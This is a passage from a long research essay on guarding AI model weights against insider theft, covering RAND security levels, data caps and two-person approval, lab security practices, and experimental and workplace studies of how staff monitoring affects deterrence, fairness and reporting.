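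A lab has to cap the total across all accounts as well as each researcher's use. RAND also suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. One researcher would need more than eight years to take 100 gigabytes, a tenth of the model, which might be enough. Fifty researchers acting together, or an intruder who controlled all their accounts, would need two months. Full use of the quotas would far exceed the overall cap that RAND gives as an example elsewhere, 1 per cent of the weights a year.

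The server enforces a cap like this just by counting bytes, so no one needs a baseline or has to judge anyone's motives. An honest person who reaches the limit loses some time. Judgement is needed only when someone asks for an exception, and it then applies to a specific request made openly.

The cap on the server that holds the weights would also hardly affect a researcher gathering evidence of a failed safety test, because forty test reports fit easily into a gigabyte. For the same reason, it wouldn't have stopped Ding, who took documents.

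Two-person approval is less automatic because it depends on the second person paying attention. Suppose each employee has a 2 per cent chance of being willing to steal. If the approver reads every request carefully, the chance that both the requester and the approver are willing is 0.02 × 0.02, or one in 2,500. If honest approvers approve half of all requests without reading them, the chance that a dishonest request succeeds rises to about one in 100, which is half the risk of having no approver. RAND also warns against any way to bypass the rule, such as a button that forces a change through.

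These controls also have drawbacks. RAND reports that its experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outgoing data, which some thought extremely useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. They also disagreed about whether labs need to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens. Much of the existing software for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, needs full access to the weights and wouldn't be allowed under RAND's level 3 rules. Safety researchers could therefore be among the first to lose their tools unless the lab builds them new ones.

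Experts have continued to favour such protections. More than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for *AI Security Priorities*. Their top ten included two hardware protections for weights and other sensitive components, but not staff monitoring. Better vetting for people with sensitive access was on the longer list. The ranking covered AI security in general, and it isn't fully independent of RAND's earlier work, since Nevo was a senior author of both.

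### What labs say they do

According to Constantin, Anthropic told the Financial Times that it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. The newspaper reported in November 2026 that the company had also recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Such recruits presumably know how foreign states approach people. They may also be used to workplaces where everyone has accepted intrusive screening as a condition of the job, which most AI researchers have not done.

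Anthropic has been more specific about structural controls. When it introduced its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, it said they included two-person approval for access to weights and limits on outgoing bandwidth. That month it also narrowed the standard so that ASL-3 no longer had to withstand insiders who had, or could request, access to the systems that process the weights. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, accuses the company of quietly dropping its commitment to strong insider protections. Whether or not "quietly" is fair, critics could compare two published versions of the policy, which outsiders cannot do with the rules for monitoring staff.

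Anthropic also publishes long safety reports, but the insider threat they cover is the company's own models. The sabotage chapter of its *Risk Report* (2026) assesses what those models might do.

The securities filing deserves more trust than a press statement because investors can sue over misleading claims. Zhou reports that Anthropic concedes in the filing, among other unflattering admissions, that its measures for complying with export controls haven't always been effective. But filings are meant to tell investors what could cost them money, and investors have little reason to ask how the company treats an employee it wrongly suspects.

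The Financial Times reported that OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and since August 2025 its head of corporate security has been Aristedes Mahairas, who spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026) adds that OpenAI trains staff in counterintelligence, including awareness of "honeypots", which in espionage usually means romantic approaches by spies. Meta restricts physical access more tightly. Its Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

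These walls are structural controls, but they also keep out colleagues who might have noticed something wrong, including safety staff from other teams.

Google DeepMind's published safety policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, refers to RAND's levels when it recommends how well to protect a model. The most detailed public account of how DeepMind's parent company monitors staff is still the one prosecutors gave in Ding's case.

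Outsiders can check only the more visible parts of the monitoring. Senior hires and the text of securities filings are public, and a visitor can see a turnstile. The reports of CIA recruits and "internal risk" roles each rely on a person familiar with the company's plans. The public has to rely on the labs to disclose what the software records, who can search those records, and how many alerts turn out to be mistaken, and the labs have said nothing about most of this.

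A second Financial Times report, on 4 December 2026, cited security reviews that found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state-backed hackers. Two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below RAND's level 3, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) gives the same rating, while Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below level 3.

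The difference matters here because level 3 is the first that RAND designed to stop insiders. The level also covers criminal hackers, so a single number can't show whether a lab just below it lacks adequate protection against its own staff or has an excellent insider programme and falls short on something else, such as the security of its suppliers.

Regular audits would help, and *AI Security Priorities* ranks the development of audit methods seventh in importance. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits, as the paper discloses. An auditor who checked only for RAND's measures would miss unfair treatment of employees. RAND wrote its security levels to protect model weights, so a lab could fully meet the third level and still suspend fifty innocent people a year.

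## Theory: when watching people deters them and when it backfires

Fifty false alerts a year might be acceptable if monitoring also deterred theft. Economists and psychologists disagree about how much it does, mainly because they make different assumptions about why most people don't steal.

### Deterrence and the inner cost of betrayal

Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose. Let b be the gain from a theft, p the chance of getting caught and punished, and F the penalty, all measured in the same units. Someone who is indifferent to risk refrains when pF > b. If a theft is worth 10 to an engineer and the penalty is 50, a one-in-ten chance of punishment makes the expected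 penalty only 5, so the engineer steals. With the same penalty, the lab has to raise p above 0.20 to prevent the theft.

The lab could also raise the penalty F. Becker showed that for people who are indifferent to risk, rare detection with harsh penalties deters as well as frequent detection with mild ones, and it costs less. AI labs can't make much use of this result because, although they can dismiss and sue people, courts decide on prison, and Ding's sentence was far below the maximum. Harsh penalties also fall on innocent people when the detector is wrong. If an honest employee faces a chance q of the same punishment, staying honest reduces the expected penalty by only (p − q)F. With p at 0.15 and q at 0.05, that is 5, compared with 7.5 if there were no false positives. So false positives weaken deterrence as well as being unfair, at least if employees know about them.

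Most people who could steal from their employer never do this arithmetic, because they would feel that they had betrayed their colleagues or would think less of themselves afterwards. If m measures how much a person wants to avoid those feelings, the person refrains when pF + m > b. Becker's model can include m in a catch-all variable that includes a person's willingness to break the law, but he varied p while holding that variable constant. The dispute is over whether m stays constant when a lab starts watching people more closely.

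Suppose the engineer's m is 6. With p at 0.10, the total is 5 + 6 = 11, which exceeds 10, so the engineer refrains. The lab then adds monitoring, which raises p to 0.15, but the engineer resents it and m drops to 2. The total is now 7.5 + 2 = 9.5, so the engineer steals. These numbers are invented, but in general, more monitoring adds F times the increase in p (2.5 here) to the total, and it backfires if m falls by more than that.

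| Situation | pF | m | b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light monitoring (p = 0.10), loyal engineer | 5 | 6 | 10 | Refrains |
| More monitoring (p = 0.15), loyalty damaged | 7.5 | 2 | 10 | Steals |
| Heavy monitoring (p = 0.25), loyalty gone | 12.5 | 0 | 10 | Refrains |
| Light monitoring (p = 0.10), no loyalty, cap on outgoing data | 5 | 0 | 4 | Refrains |

Heavy surveillance can work without any loyalty, but only for as long as the lab keeps it up. When m is 6, any p above 0.08 restrains the engineer, but once m has fallen to 2, p has to be above 0.16. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe the same pattern in law enforcement, where surveillance creates the conditions that require more surveillance. A moderate amount of monitoring is the worst choice, because it offends people without frightening them enough to deter them.

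A cap on outgoing data works differently because it lowers b. If a thief can take files worth at most 4, light monitoring deters even someone with no loyalty.

### Where the inner cost comes from

Research on fairness offers the fullest account of m. It began in the 1970s, when the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran simulated legal disputes. They distinguished control over the process (the chance to present evidence and arguments) from control over the decision. As Bobocel and Gosse recount in *Procedural Justice*, people preferred procedures that let them present their case, even when someone else gave the verdict, because they saw those procedures as fairer. Thibaut and Walker's explanation was that people know their own circumstances best, so they expect a fairer result if they can describe them. For example, an engineer who can explain a download has a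 better chance of keeping access.

People will even accept delay to get a hearing. In the 1980s New Jersey sent car-accident claims of up to $15,000 to a quick, non-binding arbitration hearing, hoping to ease the load on its courts. MacCoun, who helped evaluate the scheme, reports in *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (2005) that cases took longer, and that private settlements fell from 92 to 45 per cent as people chose a hearing instead. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated telling their side of the story as more important than winning.

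People may like having a say partly because it gives them false hope. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) found that people who have a say tend to think they will get what they want. That might also help explain what Bobocel and Gosse call the frustration effect, in which having a say sometimes leaves people less satisfied with the outcome.

A hearing is only one part of a fair procedure. In 1980 Gerald Leventhal, a social psychologist who studied how groups divide rewards, proposed six rules that people might use to judge whether a procedure is fair.

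| Leventhal's rule | What it requires | How a monitoring programme could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same treatment across people and over time | The lab logs engineers' laptops but exempts executives' |
| Bias suppression | Decision-makers set aside self-interest and preconceptions | A manager accused in a safety complaint decides whether to investigate the person who made it |
| Accuracy | Decisions rest on good information and informed opinion | An analyst treats a high file count as proof of theft |
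| Correctability | Someone can change or reverse a wrong decision | A suspended employee has nobody to appeal to |
| Representativeness | The process reflects the concerns of everyone it affects, which most researchers take to include voice | The lab sets alert rules without consulting the safety evaluators who will trigger them |
| Ethicality | The procedure fits people's moral standards, including those on privacy | Software reads an employee's messages to a doctor |

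Leventhal was mostly speculating, but later studies supported the list. For *What Is Procedural Justice?*, Tyler interviewed 652 Chicago residents who had recently dealt with the police or the courts. Seven things independently affected how fair they thought the officials had been, including honesty, the chance to correct errors and how hard the officials had tried to be fair. Consistency was not one of the seven, although four earlier studies had found it to be the main standard. A driver stopped by the police probably doesn't know how they treated other drivers. Colleagues at a lab tell each other how they were treated, so consistency is likely to matter more there.

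The rules can also conflict. A single alert threshold for everyone is consistent but will keep flagging safety evaluators for doing their jobs. Giving evaluators their own threshold is more accurate, but some of their colleagues will see it as favouritism. Tyler gives a similar example from sentencing, where a judge who fits each punishment to the offender will give different sentences for the same crime.

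Allan Lind and Tom Tyler argued in 1988 that people want more from a fair procedure than a better result. Later experiments supported them. People who could speak only after the decision was final still rated the procedure as fairer than people who had no say did. Lind and Tyler's explanation was that the way an authority treats people shows them their standing in the group. A security officer who questions an engineer politely and explains the reason for the questions is still treating the engineer as a colleague. McNall and Roch apply this idea to workplace monitoring in *Effects of Electronic Monitoring Types on Perceptions of Procedural Justice, Interpersonal Justice*, and suggest that employees may see a supervisor's tracking of what they do outside their work as a sign of distrust, which can threaten their self-worth.

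Respectful treatment probably matters especially at a lab because employees can't check much else. The detection rules are secret, so few people know how accurate the alerts are. Lind and another psychologist, Kees van den Bos, proposed that people who can't tell whether an outcome is fair, or whether to trust an authority, judge by the fairness of the process they can see. MacCoun also cites a review of 45 studies, which found that fair procedures typically matter most when the outcome is bad. A false alarm is a bad outcome for an innocent employee, so how the security team treats them that day could affect them more than years of routine logging.

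Tyler's later work connects fair treatment to legitimacy, which makes people feel obliged to obey an authority even when nobody is checking. Legitimacy would then be a large part of m. *Recent Publications on Procedural Fairness* (2018) includes the abstract of a review of 64 studies in which procedural justice, legitimacy and compliance with the law all correlated with one another. But correlations can't show that fairness came first, because the police may be more polite to people who follow the rules.

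The evidence is also less clear for harmful acts. In the samples Colquitt and colleagues reviewed, trust and commitment helped to explain why employees who felt fairly treated did better work and were more helpful, but not the link between fairness and counterproductive work behaviour, meaning voluntary acts that harm an employer or colleagues, from loafing to theft. Emotions did seem to explain some of fairness's effects on behaviour. If anger matters more than loyalty for harmful acts, m may be quite unstable, falling after one hostile interview and recovering after an apology.

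### Crowding out and reactance

Frey (1993), in *Does Monitoring Increase Work Effort?*, explained in economic terms how monitoring could lower m. He argued that employees who feel bound to their employer by more than a written contract take closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and respond by working less. This is called crowding out, because outside control displaces a motive that people already had. It works against the disciplining effect, which is the deterrence in Becker's model. Frey expected crowding out to be stronger in personal relationships and discipline to be stronger in abstract ones, such as those in a competitive market.

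A lab has both kinds of relationship. Researchers who learn that their own manager has been reading their messages have good reason to take it personally, but few people would feel insulted by a server that measures how much data everyone transfers. If Frey is right, the effect of monitoring depends on who does it as well as how much of it there is.

Frey was writing about effort, though, and giving up weekend work is very different from selling secrets. Frey and Jegen (2000) surveyed the evidence in *Motivation Crowding Theory* and found that outside rewards and punishments sometimes strengthen people's inner motivation instead. Some engineers may welcome logs that protect a model they spent two years building. Theory alone can't settle which reaction is more common, but experimenters have tested how people react when their tasks are monitored.

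Reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that seems lost, is a separate reaction. The psychologist Jack Brehm, who proposed the idea in 1966, expected people to find an option more attractive once someone had forbidden it. In the formula, that raises b and leaves m unchanged. An engineer who never cared about using a personal laptop at work may start to want one when the lab bans it. Reactance seems more likely to lead to workarounds than to espionage, but an engineer who moves files to an unmonitored account still creates a security hole and sets off the same alerts as a thief.

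### Colleagues as detectors

The chance of catching a thief also depends on their colleagues. Let t be the chance that software detects a theft, and r the chance that a colleague notices and reports it. The thief escapes only if both fail, so the overall chance of detection is 1 − (1 − t)(1 − r). If t is 0.5 and r is 0.4, that is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.70.

Suppose that more surveillance lifts t to 0.6, but employees grow wary of the security team and r falls to 0.2. The overall chance is now 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the lab catches slightly fewer thieves than before, even though it paid for better software. To catch as many as before, it would have to keep r at 0.25.

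The result depends heavily on the formula's assumption that software and colleagues succeed or fail independently of each other. If colleagues spot only clumsy thieves whom the software would have caught anyway, the overall chance of catching a thief is t, which rises from 0.5 to 0.6. If software and colleagues catch entirely different thieves, the two chances add up, and the total falls further than the formula predicts, from 0.9 to 0.8. The cases at Google and OpenAI suggest that the two groups of thieves overlap far from completely. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge knew something that wasn't in the upload logs, and OpenAI's software couldn't detect a recorder behind a television.

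Deterrence differs slightly from detection because it depends on how likely the thief thinks they are to be caught. A thief who worries about software but never thinks about colleagues would respond to the rise in t and ignore the fall in r.

Fairness research gives more reason to expect a fall in r than a fall in m. Reporting a worrying incident is extra effort on the lab's behalf, much like the helpful behaviour that Colquitt and colleagues could explain through trust and commitment. An employee who has lost trust in the lab may well stop volunteering information, even if they never steal anything.

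### People whom fairness doesn't reach

Fair treatment works best on employees who care what the lab thinks of them. An engineer angry about a missed promotion may care, and a proper hearing might prevent sabotage, but a recruited spy who took the job to steal probably doesn't care.

Tyler and Mentovich report an experiment showing that the effect of disrespect depends on group membership. An experimenter treated students at the University of California, Berkeley, disrespectfully while wearing a sweater from either Berkeley or Stanford, a rival university. The students' self-esteem fell only when the sweater was from Berkeley. MacCoun describes a similar pattern in a survey of union members. Most were more willing to accept a supervisor's decision if they thought the procedure was fair, but those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and weakly with American society were not. Neither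 study involved spies, but both suggest that a lab's courtesy would have little effect on someone loyal to a foreign intelligence service. That person's m is close to zero, so the lab has to rely on raising p or lowering b.

Fairness may still help against spies indirectly. Martin and Mercer's case histories suggest that most known insiders turned after they joined, so good treatment might keep some loyal employees from becoming spies. Colleagues of a committed spy are also more likely to report something odd if they trust the security team. If a foreign government threatens an employee's family, the employee has more reason to tell the lab when they expect a fair hearing.

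Employees who leak for reasons of conscience don't fit the formula well. Someone who believes the lab is hiding a dangerous test result may feel that keeping quiet would be the betrayal. For that person m is negative, so it pushes them towards disclosure. A polite explanation of the monitoring policy won't change this, because they object to the lab's conduct.

Such a person might also suspect that the politeness is a tactic, and some scholars share the worry. If people accept bad outcomes because they had their say, an employer can offer them a say instead of a better outcome. MacCoun recounts a case in which lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer doubted that she would accept it without a hearing. The judge dressed as if for a trial and listened to her account in an otherwise empty courtroom, and she then accepted the settlement. Critics call this kind of effect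 "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see that a system works against them. One critic argued in 1985 that companies use limited employee participation to win loyalty from people whose interests conflict with the company's. A lab could do the same by granting a sympathetic interview to a researcher it has already decided to dismiss.

Defenders of the research reply that they have warned about this themselves since at least the 1980s. They have, but their warnings don't make the tactic less effective. MacCoun's better answer is to compare what people believe about a procedure with how it actually determines outcomes. Leventhal's rules also help, because a sympathetic interview that gives the researcher a voice still fails on accuracy and correctability if nothing the researcher says can change the decision.

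Asking employees how they feel is a poor way to check whether an investigation was fair. MacCoun cites research in which people choosing a procedure beforehand wanted the one most likely to get them a good result, but afterwards judged it by how well the officials had treated them. A survey after an investigation will therefore mostly measure whether the investigators were polite. The lab would learn more by counting the suspensions it lifted because of what employees said at their hearings.

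## Laboratory experiments: how monitored people behave

According to the theory above, more monitoring backfires if it reduces loyalty more than it increases fear. Experimenters can test this by choosing at random whom to monitor and giving everyone the same chance to misbehave. The random choice matters because employers don't monitor at random. For example, a company may have installed cameras because its staff were already stealing. Most of these experiments concern electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record and analyse how employees work. They involve people who might slack off or cheat a little, rather than spies.

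### Does surveillance make people cheat?

In *Stripped of agency*, Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023) argue that monitoring can cause the misconduct employers want it to prevent. They ran a survey and an experiment, and described both in a Harvard Business Review article for managers, which EQ Consultants (2022) reposted.

The researchers surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Employers with unruly staff may buy more monitoring software, and the most closely monitored jobs may be more frustrating even without monitoring.

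The experiment is better evidence. The researchers gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat, and those who expected surveillance were more likely to do so. They were also more likely to say that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour, while unmonitored participants tended to take responsibility themselves.

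Thiel and colleagues conclude that monitored people feel less responsible for what they do, so their conscience restrains them less. Frey's explanation is instead that employees resent being distrusted. For comparison, a driver who slows down only for speed cameras may not resent the police, but has come to think that preventing speeding is their job.

The blame may have followed the cheating instead of causing it, because someone who has just cheated has a motive to say that somebody else was responsible. The article for managers doesn't give the cheating rates, and it mentions no penalty for getting caught. If there was none, the experiment tested any effect monitoring has on people's consciences without most of what makes it a deterrent. An engineer who is caught at an AI lab risks dismissal, a lawsuit and possibly prison.

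The researchers also varied how fairly they treated people. The administrator was more respectful to some participants than to others, and some didn't get the cash reward they had been promised. Monitored participants were less likely to cheat if they felt fairly treated. The researchers varied interactional and distributive justice but didn't change the monitoring procedure. They sensibly advise employers to give staff a say in when surveillance is appropriate, but this experiment didn't test that advice. The unpaid reward also complicates the result, since people may cheat to recover money they think they are owed.

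Burbano and Chiles (2022), in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct*, got the opposite result on monitoring. They hired people through an online marketplace to enter information into the contact pages of websites. The workers could also earn a bonus by phoning the websites' owners to leave a scripted voicemail or conduct a short survey. Unknown to the workers, the researchers owned all the websites and phone numbers, so they could see who had skipped the work or claimed a bonus for a call they never made.

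Some workers read a message about the employer's ethical values, some read one about its social and environmental values, and the rest read neither. In each group, the researchers warned some workers that the employer might monitor them. The warning reduced misconduct, even on the website task, where workers had little reason to believe it. The effect there was less robust than for the bonus calls.

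The messages about values also reduced misconduct among workers who hadn't received the warning, but adding them to the warning achieved very little. This may be because warned workers felt that the employer trusted them less, and the messages no longer made them feel that they shared its values. Burbano and Chiles describe the evidence for this explanation as suggestive.

In the formula from the last section, the warning raised p, the chance of getting caught, and the messages raised m, how much betrayal would trouble the person. The warning deterred people by itself, but it wiped out most of the messages' effect on m. That should worry AI labs more than most employers, because many of their staff joined out of a belief in the lab's mission. However, the workers in the experiment had read a paragraph about values only a few minutes earlier, and a conviction held for ten years is probably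 harder to dislodge.

It isn't obvious why the two experiments disagree. Frey expected discipline to prevail in distant relationships, but both experiments involved distant relationships. The gig workers were hired online for a single task, and the participants in *Stripped of agency* weren't close to the researchers. The results may differ because participants expected different consequences if they got caught. An employer who discovers a fake phone call can refuse to pay for it. The gig-work experiment is the better guide to theft because it measured real misconduct in a paid job.

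### The price of a forced minimum

The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested a limit on choice rather than surveillance in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their two-player game, an "agent" represents the employee and a "principal" represents the employer. According to Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), a replication attempt with the same main title, the agent starts with 120 units of experimental money and decides how many to transfer to the principal, who receives two units for each one the agent gives up. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to force a minimum transfer or leave the choice entirely to the agent.

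Falk and Kosfeld found that agents gave less on average when the principal imposed a low or medium minimum than when the principal left them free to choose. Agents apparently took the minimum as a sign of distrust. If agents cared only about money, the principal would do better by imposing a minimum, because they would give exactly that amount instead of nothing. A minimum of 10, for example, guarantees the principal 20 units.

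An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that of ten agents left free, four would give nothing and six would give 30 each, an average of 18. With a forced minimum of 10, the selfish four give 10 each. If the other six take offence and cut their transfers to 15, the average falls to 13 and control backfires. If they cut them only to 25, the average rises to 19 and the principal gains from control, despite losing some goodwill.

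Later results look more like the second case. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer tried to repeat the medium version and described the attempt in their subtitle as unsuccessful. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then repeated the low and medium versions four times with 476 students in total. They largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but found them usually too small to cancel out much of the benefit of control. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed.

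Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students questionnaires about work motivation in imaginary situations. The answers were much like those in the original study, even though behaviour in the game was not. So they ran the game again with 228 people who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and this time the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. One likely reason is that being generous costs agents nothing in such a game, so they give a lot when they feel trusted and have more to take back when they don't. Whatever the reason, studies that ask people to imagine how they would react to control may exaggerate the backlash.

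A forced minimum is closer to a structural control than to monitoring, since it restricts what the agent can do without recording anything. The result therefore counts against the view that people don't mind limits as long as nobody is watching them. But the principal in the game chose to restrict one particular agent, who could reasonably take it personally. In a later version with an informal agreement between the players, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both. A lab that caps outgoing data should probably apply the cap to executives too, and tell everyone that it does.

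The averages also combine two opposite effects. A forced minimum makes the least generous agents give more, but it reduces giving among agents who were giving more than required. A lab trying to prevent theft has to worry about its worst employee, so it might gladly accept that tradeoff. Reporting a colleague or a security hole is voluntary, like the generous transfers, so the same tradeoff could be bad for reporting.

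### What people accept

Alge (2001), in *Effects of computer surveillance on perceptions of privacy and procedural justice*, studied which features make surveillance more acceptable. Temporary workers did computer and web tasks. According to McNall and Roch, Alge evaluated some workers only on information relevant to their performance, and others also on irrelevant information, such as what they did during breaks. Alge also varied whether the workers had any input into the process.

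Workers felt that their privacy was invaded less, and thought the procedure fairer, when the monitoring covered only their work and when they had some input. Felt invasion of privacy fully accounted for the effect on fairness of limiting monitoring to work, so monitoring people's breaks seemed unfair because it seemed intrusive. It accounted for only part of the effect of having input, so workers evidently valued a say for some other reason as well, perhaps because it signalled respect.

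Alge measured how people felt, which doesn't show that they would have behaved better. Still, the experiment comes closer than *Stripped of agency* to testing what a lab could change about its monitoring. A log of who opens the model weights is plainly relevant to security, unlike a record of someone's messages to a doctor. But a security team might consider many other things relevant that an employee might not, including debts, holidays abroad and logins at midnight. It is harder to define what is relevant to a search for spies than to a clerk's job, so labs will find Alge's first condition harder to meet.

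McNall and Roch compared kinds of monitoring by asking 246 people to read about different ways of evaluating performance. Readers rated computer monitoring as the fairest procedure, but they thought a supervisor watching in person, without any technology, was the most respectful and least invasive. The computer monitoring only recorded keystrokes and produced statistics about work. It didn't cover email or web use, so its fairness rating can't be applied to software that searches staff messages. The situations were also imaginary, with the weakness that Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found.

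### When the watcher is an AI

Labs can also have AI do the monitoring, as OpenAI reportedly does to trace leaks. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, Schlund and Zitek (2024) tested whether people react differently to monitoring by AI than to monitoring by humans. They expected people to feel more constrained by AI, because people tend to think software can't take context into account and to overestimate how well other humans understand them.

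| Study | Participants and task | Measure | AI watcher | Human watcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 107 people recalling both kinds of surveillance | Wish to resist (1–7) | 3.54 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 157 students inventing theme-park attractions | Ideas per person | 6.07 | 8.37 |
| 2 | Same | Criticised the surveillance | 30.9% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 117 people at a university, same task | Ideas per person | 6.18 | 7.74 |
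| 3 | Same | Criticised the surveillance | 11.7% | 0% |
| 4 | 814 people imagining a call-centre job, with calls analysed to evaluate them | Wish to quit (1–7) | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| 4 | Same, with calls analysed to help them improve | Wish to quit (1–7) | 4.34 | 4.55 |

The second and third studies are the most informative because they recorded what people did. Students met in small groups on Zoom to think of themes for a theme park. Each group was supposedly monitored by either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed", which was actually an ordinary Zoom account. After three minutes, every group received a message that it wasn't producing enough ideas. The students then worked alone on attractions for the park. Those with the AI monitor came up with about two fewer ideas than those with the research assistant, a difference of roughly half a standard deviation.

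In the second study, the assistant spoke to the students and then left, while the AI feed stayed throughout and sent its message in writing. This could explain some of the difference in results. Schlund and Zitek made the two conditions match on these points in the third study, and the gap in ideas shrank slightly but remained. Only seven people criticised the AI in that study, so the 11.7 per cent figure is imprecise. People who felt less autonomy were more likely to criticise, but autonomy didn't explain the drop in ideas. The researchers had treated having fewer ideas as a form of resistance, but the students may have been distracted or discouraged.

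Every group got the same complaint regardless of its performance, so for groups that were doing well it was in effect a false alarm. One student correctly objected that the AI "wasn't that accurate". The experiment therefore resembles a monitoring programme in which most alerts point to innocent people, and it suggests that people react worse to a wrong accusation when it comes from a machine. A lab could conclude that a person, not an automatic notice, should make first contact with an employee after an alert. That person would also need the authority to drop the matter, because otherwise they would only be delivering the notice more politely.

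None of the four studies included an unmonitored group, so they show that people prefer human monitoring to AI monitoring but not how much harm either does. The studies also didn't give people a choice between an AI that scans everything and discards nearly all of it and a colleague who reads their messages, and some employees might well prefer the AI.

In the fourth study, the purpose of the surveillance mattered more than who carried it out. Among people imagining an AI watcher, the wish to quit was 0.86 points lower when the analysis was meant to help them improve. The gap between AI and human evaluation was only 0.28 points, which could be chance. A security team can't honestly describe a search for thieves as career development, but it could apply the finding to carelessness. For example, software could privately warn an engineer who is about to share a confidential folder with the whole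 company.

In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance*, Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) surveyed 435 European online workers three times. They argue that stripping behaviour of its context is an overlooked reason why workers resist algorithmic surveillance or find ways around it. Even a three-round survey can't establish causes as an experiment can, but the argument fits the safety evaluators whose ordinary work sets off alerts.

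### From a few dollars to a career in secrets

The obvious objection to these experiments is that the participants had nothing worth stealing. Most would never deal with the experimenter again, and they could gain only a few dollars or some free time, whereas Linwei Ding hoped to build a company on what he took.

Higher stakes could make monitoring more or less effective at a lab than in these experiments. Harsher penalties should make it deter better than in a game with no punishment, but a bigger prize makes theft more tempting. People who would fake a phone call for a small bonus may also be quite unlike people who would sell a model to a foreign government.

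The rarity of thieves is a harder problem for these experiments than the difference in stakes. In the earlier example of a lab with two thieves among 5,000 staff, a random sample of 200 employees would contain an average of 0.08 thieves. The lab could learn a good deal about its honest majority from an experiment of that size, but almost nothing about the thieves. The experiments are therefore more useful for predicting carelessness and workarounds than for predicting espionage. Someone who cheats slightly on a dull task has something in common with an engineer who moves files to a personal laptop because the approved system is slow.

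The experiments also capture people's first reaction to surveillance, within minutes of hearing about it, whereas lab staff may live with it for years. Over that time they may stop noticing the logs, or they may grow resentful as one colleague after another has to explain a harmless download. Lab employees also have some choice about where they work, so people who can't bear monitoring may turn down the job or leave. The remaining staff would then be calmer about monitoring, but the lab could lose some of its most independent-minded researchers.

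The biggest gap in these experiments is reporting. The experimenters measured cheating, generosity, effort and opinions, but didn't give participants a chance to report a colleague's misconduct or own up to a security hole. The nearest equivalent is the generosity of agents in Falk and Kosfeld's game, but those agents could give only money, which couldn't incriminate them. At a lab, fear of the security team could keep employees from reporting even if they still felt goodwill towards the lab.

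## Workplace studies: what changed when monitoring or explanations changed

People in studies of real workplaces have jobs to lose, something worth stealing, and months or years to steal it. Employers rarely let researchers choose at random whom to monitor. But sometimes a company introduces monitoring at some sites before others for reasons unrelated to staff behaviour, so researchers can compare the sites. The best evidence of this kind favours monitoring.

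### Theft-detection software in restaurants

Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants from five American chains that installed software to detect theft by waiters and bartenders. In the most common trick, after a customer pays for a drink, the waiter uses the restaurant's computer to move it to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. The waiter reprints the first bill without the drink and pockets the difference. The software sent managers a weekly report naming the servers it had caught. The vendor designed it to miss a lot of theft because falsely flagging an employee has such serious consequences.

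The vendor's team installed the software on its own schedule, so the timing had little to do with how much anyone was stealing. This let Pierce and colleagues compare the change at each restaurant with the change over the same weeks at restaurants still waiting for the software. The vendor also ran the software on old sales records and found earlier thefts that managers had never seen.

Detected theft fell by 22 per cent, or about $24 a week per restaurant. The weekly reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although some restaurants had dropped out of the data by then. Total revenue rose by $2,975 a week, about 7 per cent.

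Most of the drop in theft came from existing staff stealing less. The researchers found about the same fall when they compared servers with their own earlier records as when they compared whole restaurants. Managers said they rarely fired the people named in the reports, partly because they would have had to replace so many. Some also worried that accusations would cause resentment. Most managers instead told staff about the software, either in casual conversation or in an announcement. Servers with a record of theft became more likely to leave, but not in the two weeks after a report named them, so they probably weren't being fired.

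The revenue figure is harder to explain because it is more than 100 times the fall in detected theft. Pierce and colleagues suggest that servers who could no longer steal worked harder for tips, or that the software deterred far more theft than it could detect. But they estimate that existing servers sold only about $2 more per hour. With 15 or 16 servers working about 22 hours a week, that comes to roughly $700 a week, so most of the increase must have come from something else. Servers with no record of theft started working about two more hours a week, and the restaurants began ranking servers by productivity at the same time. Bartenders, who weren't ranked, sold more too, but the evidence that they stole less is weak.

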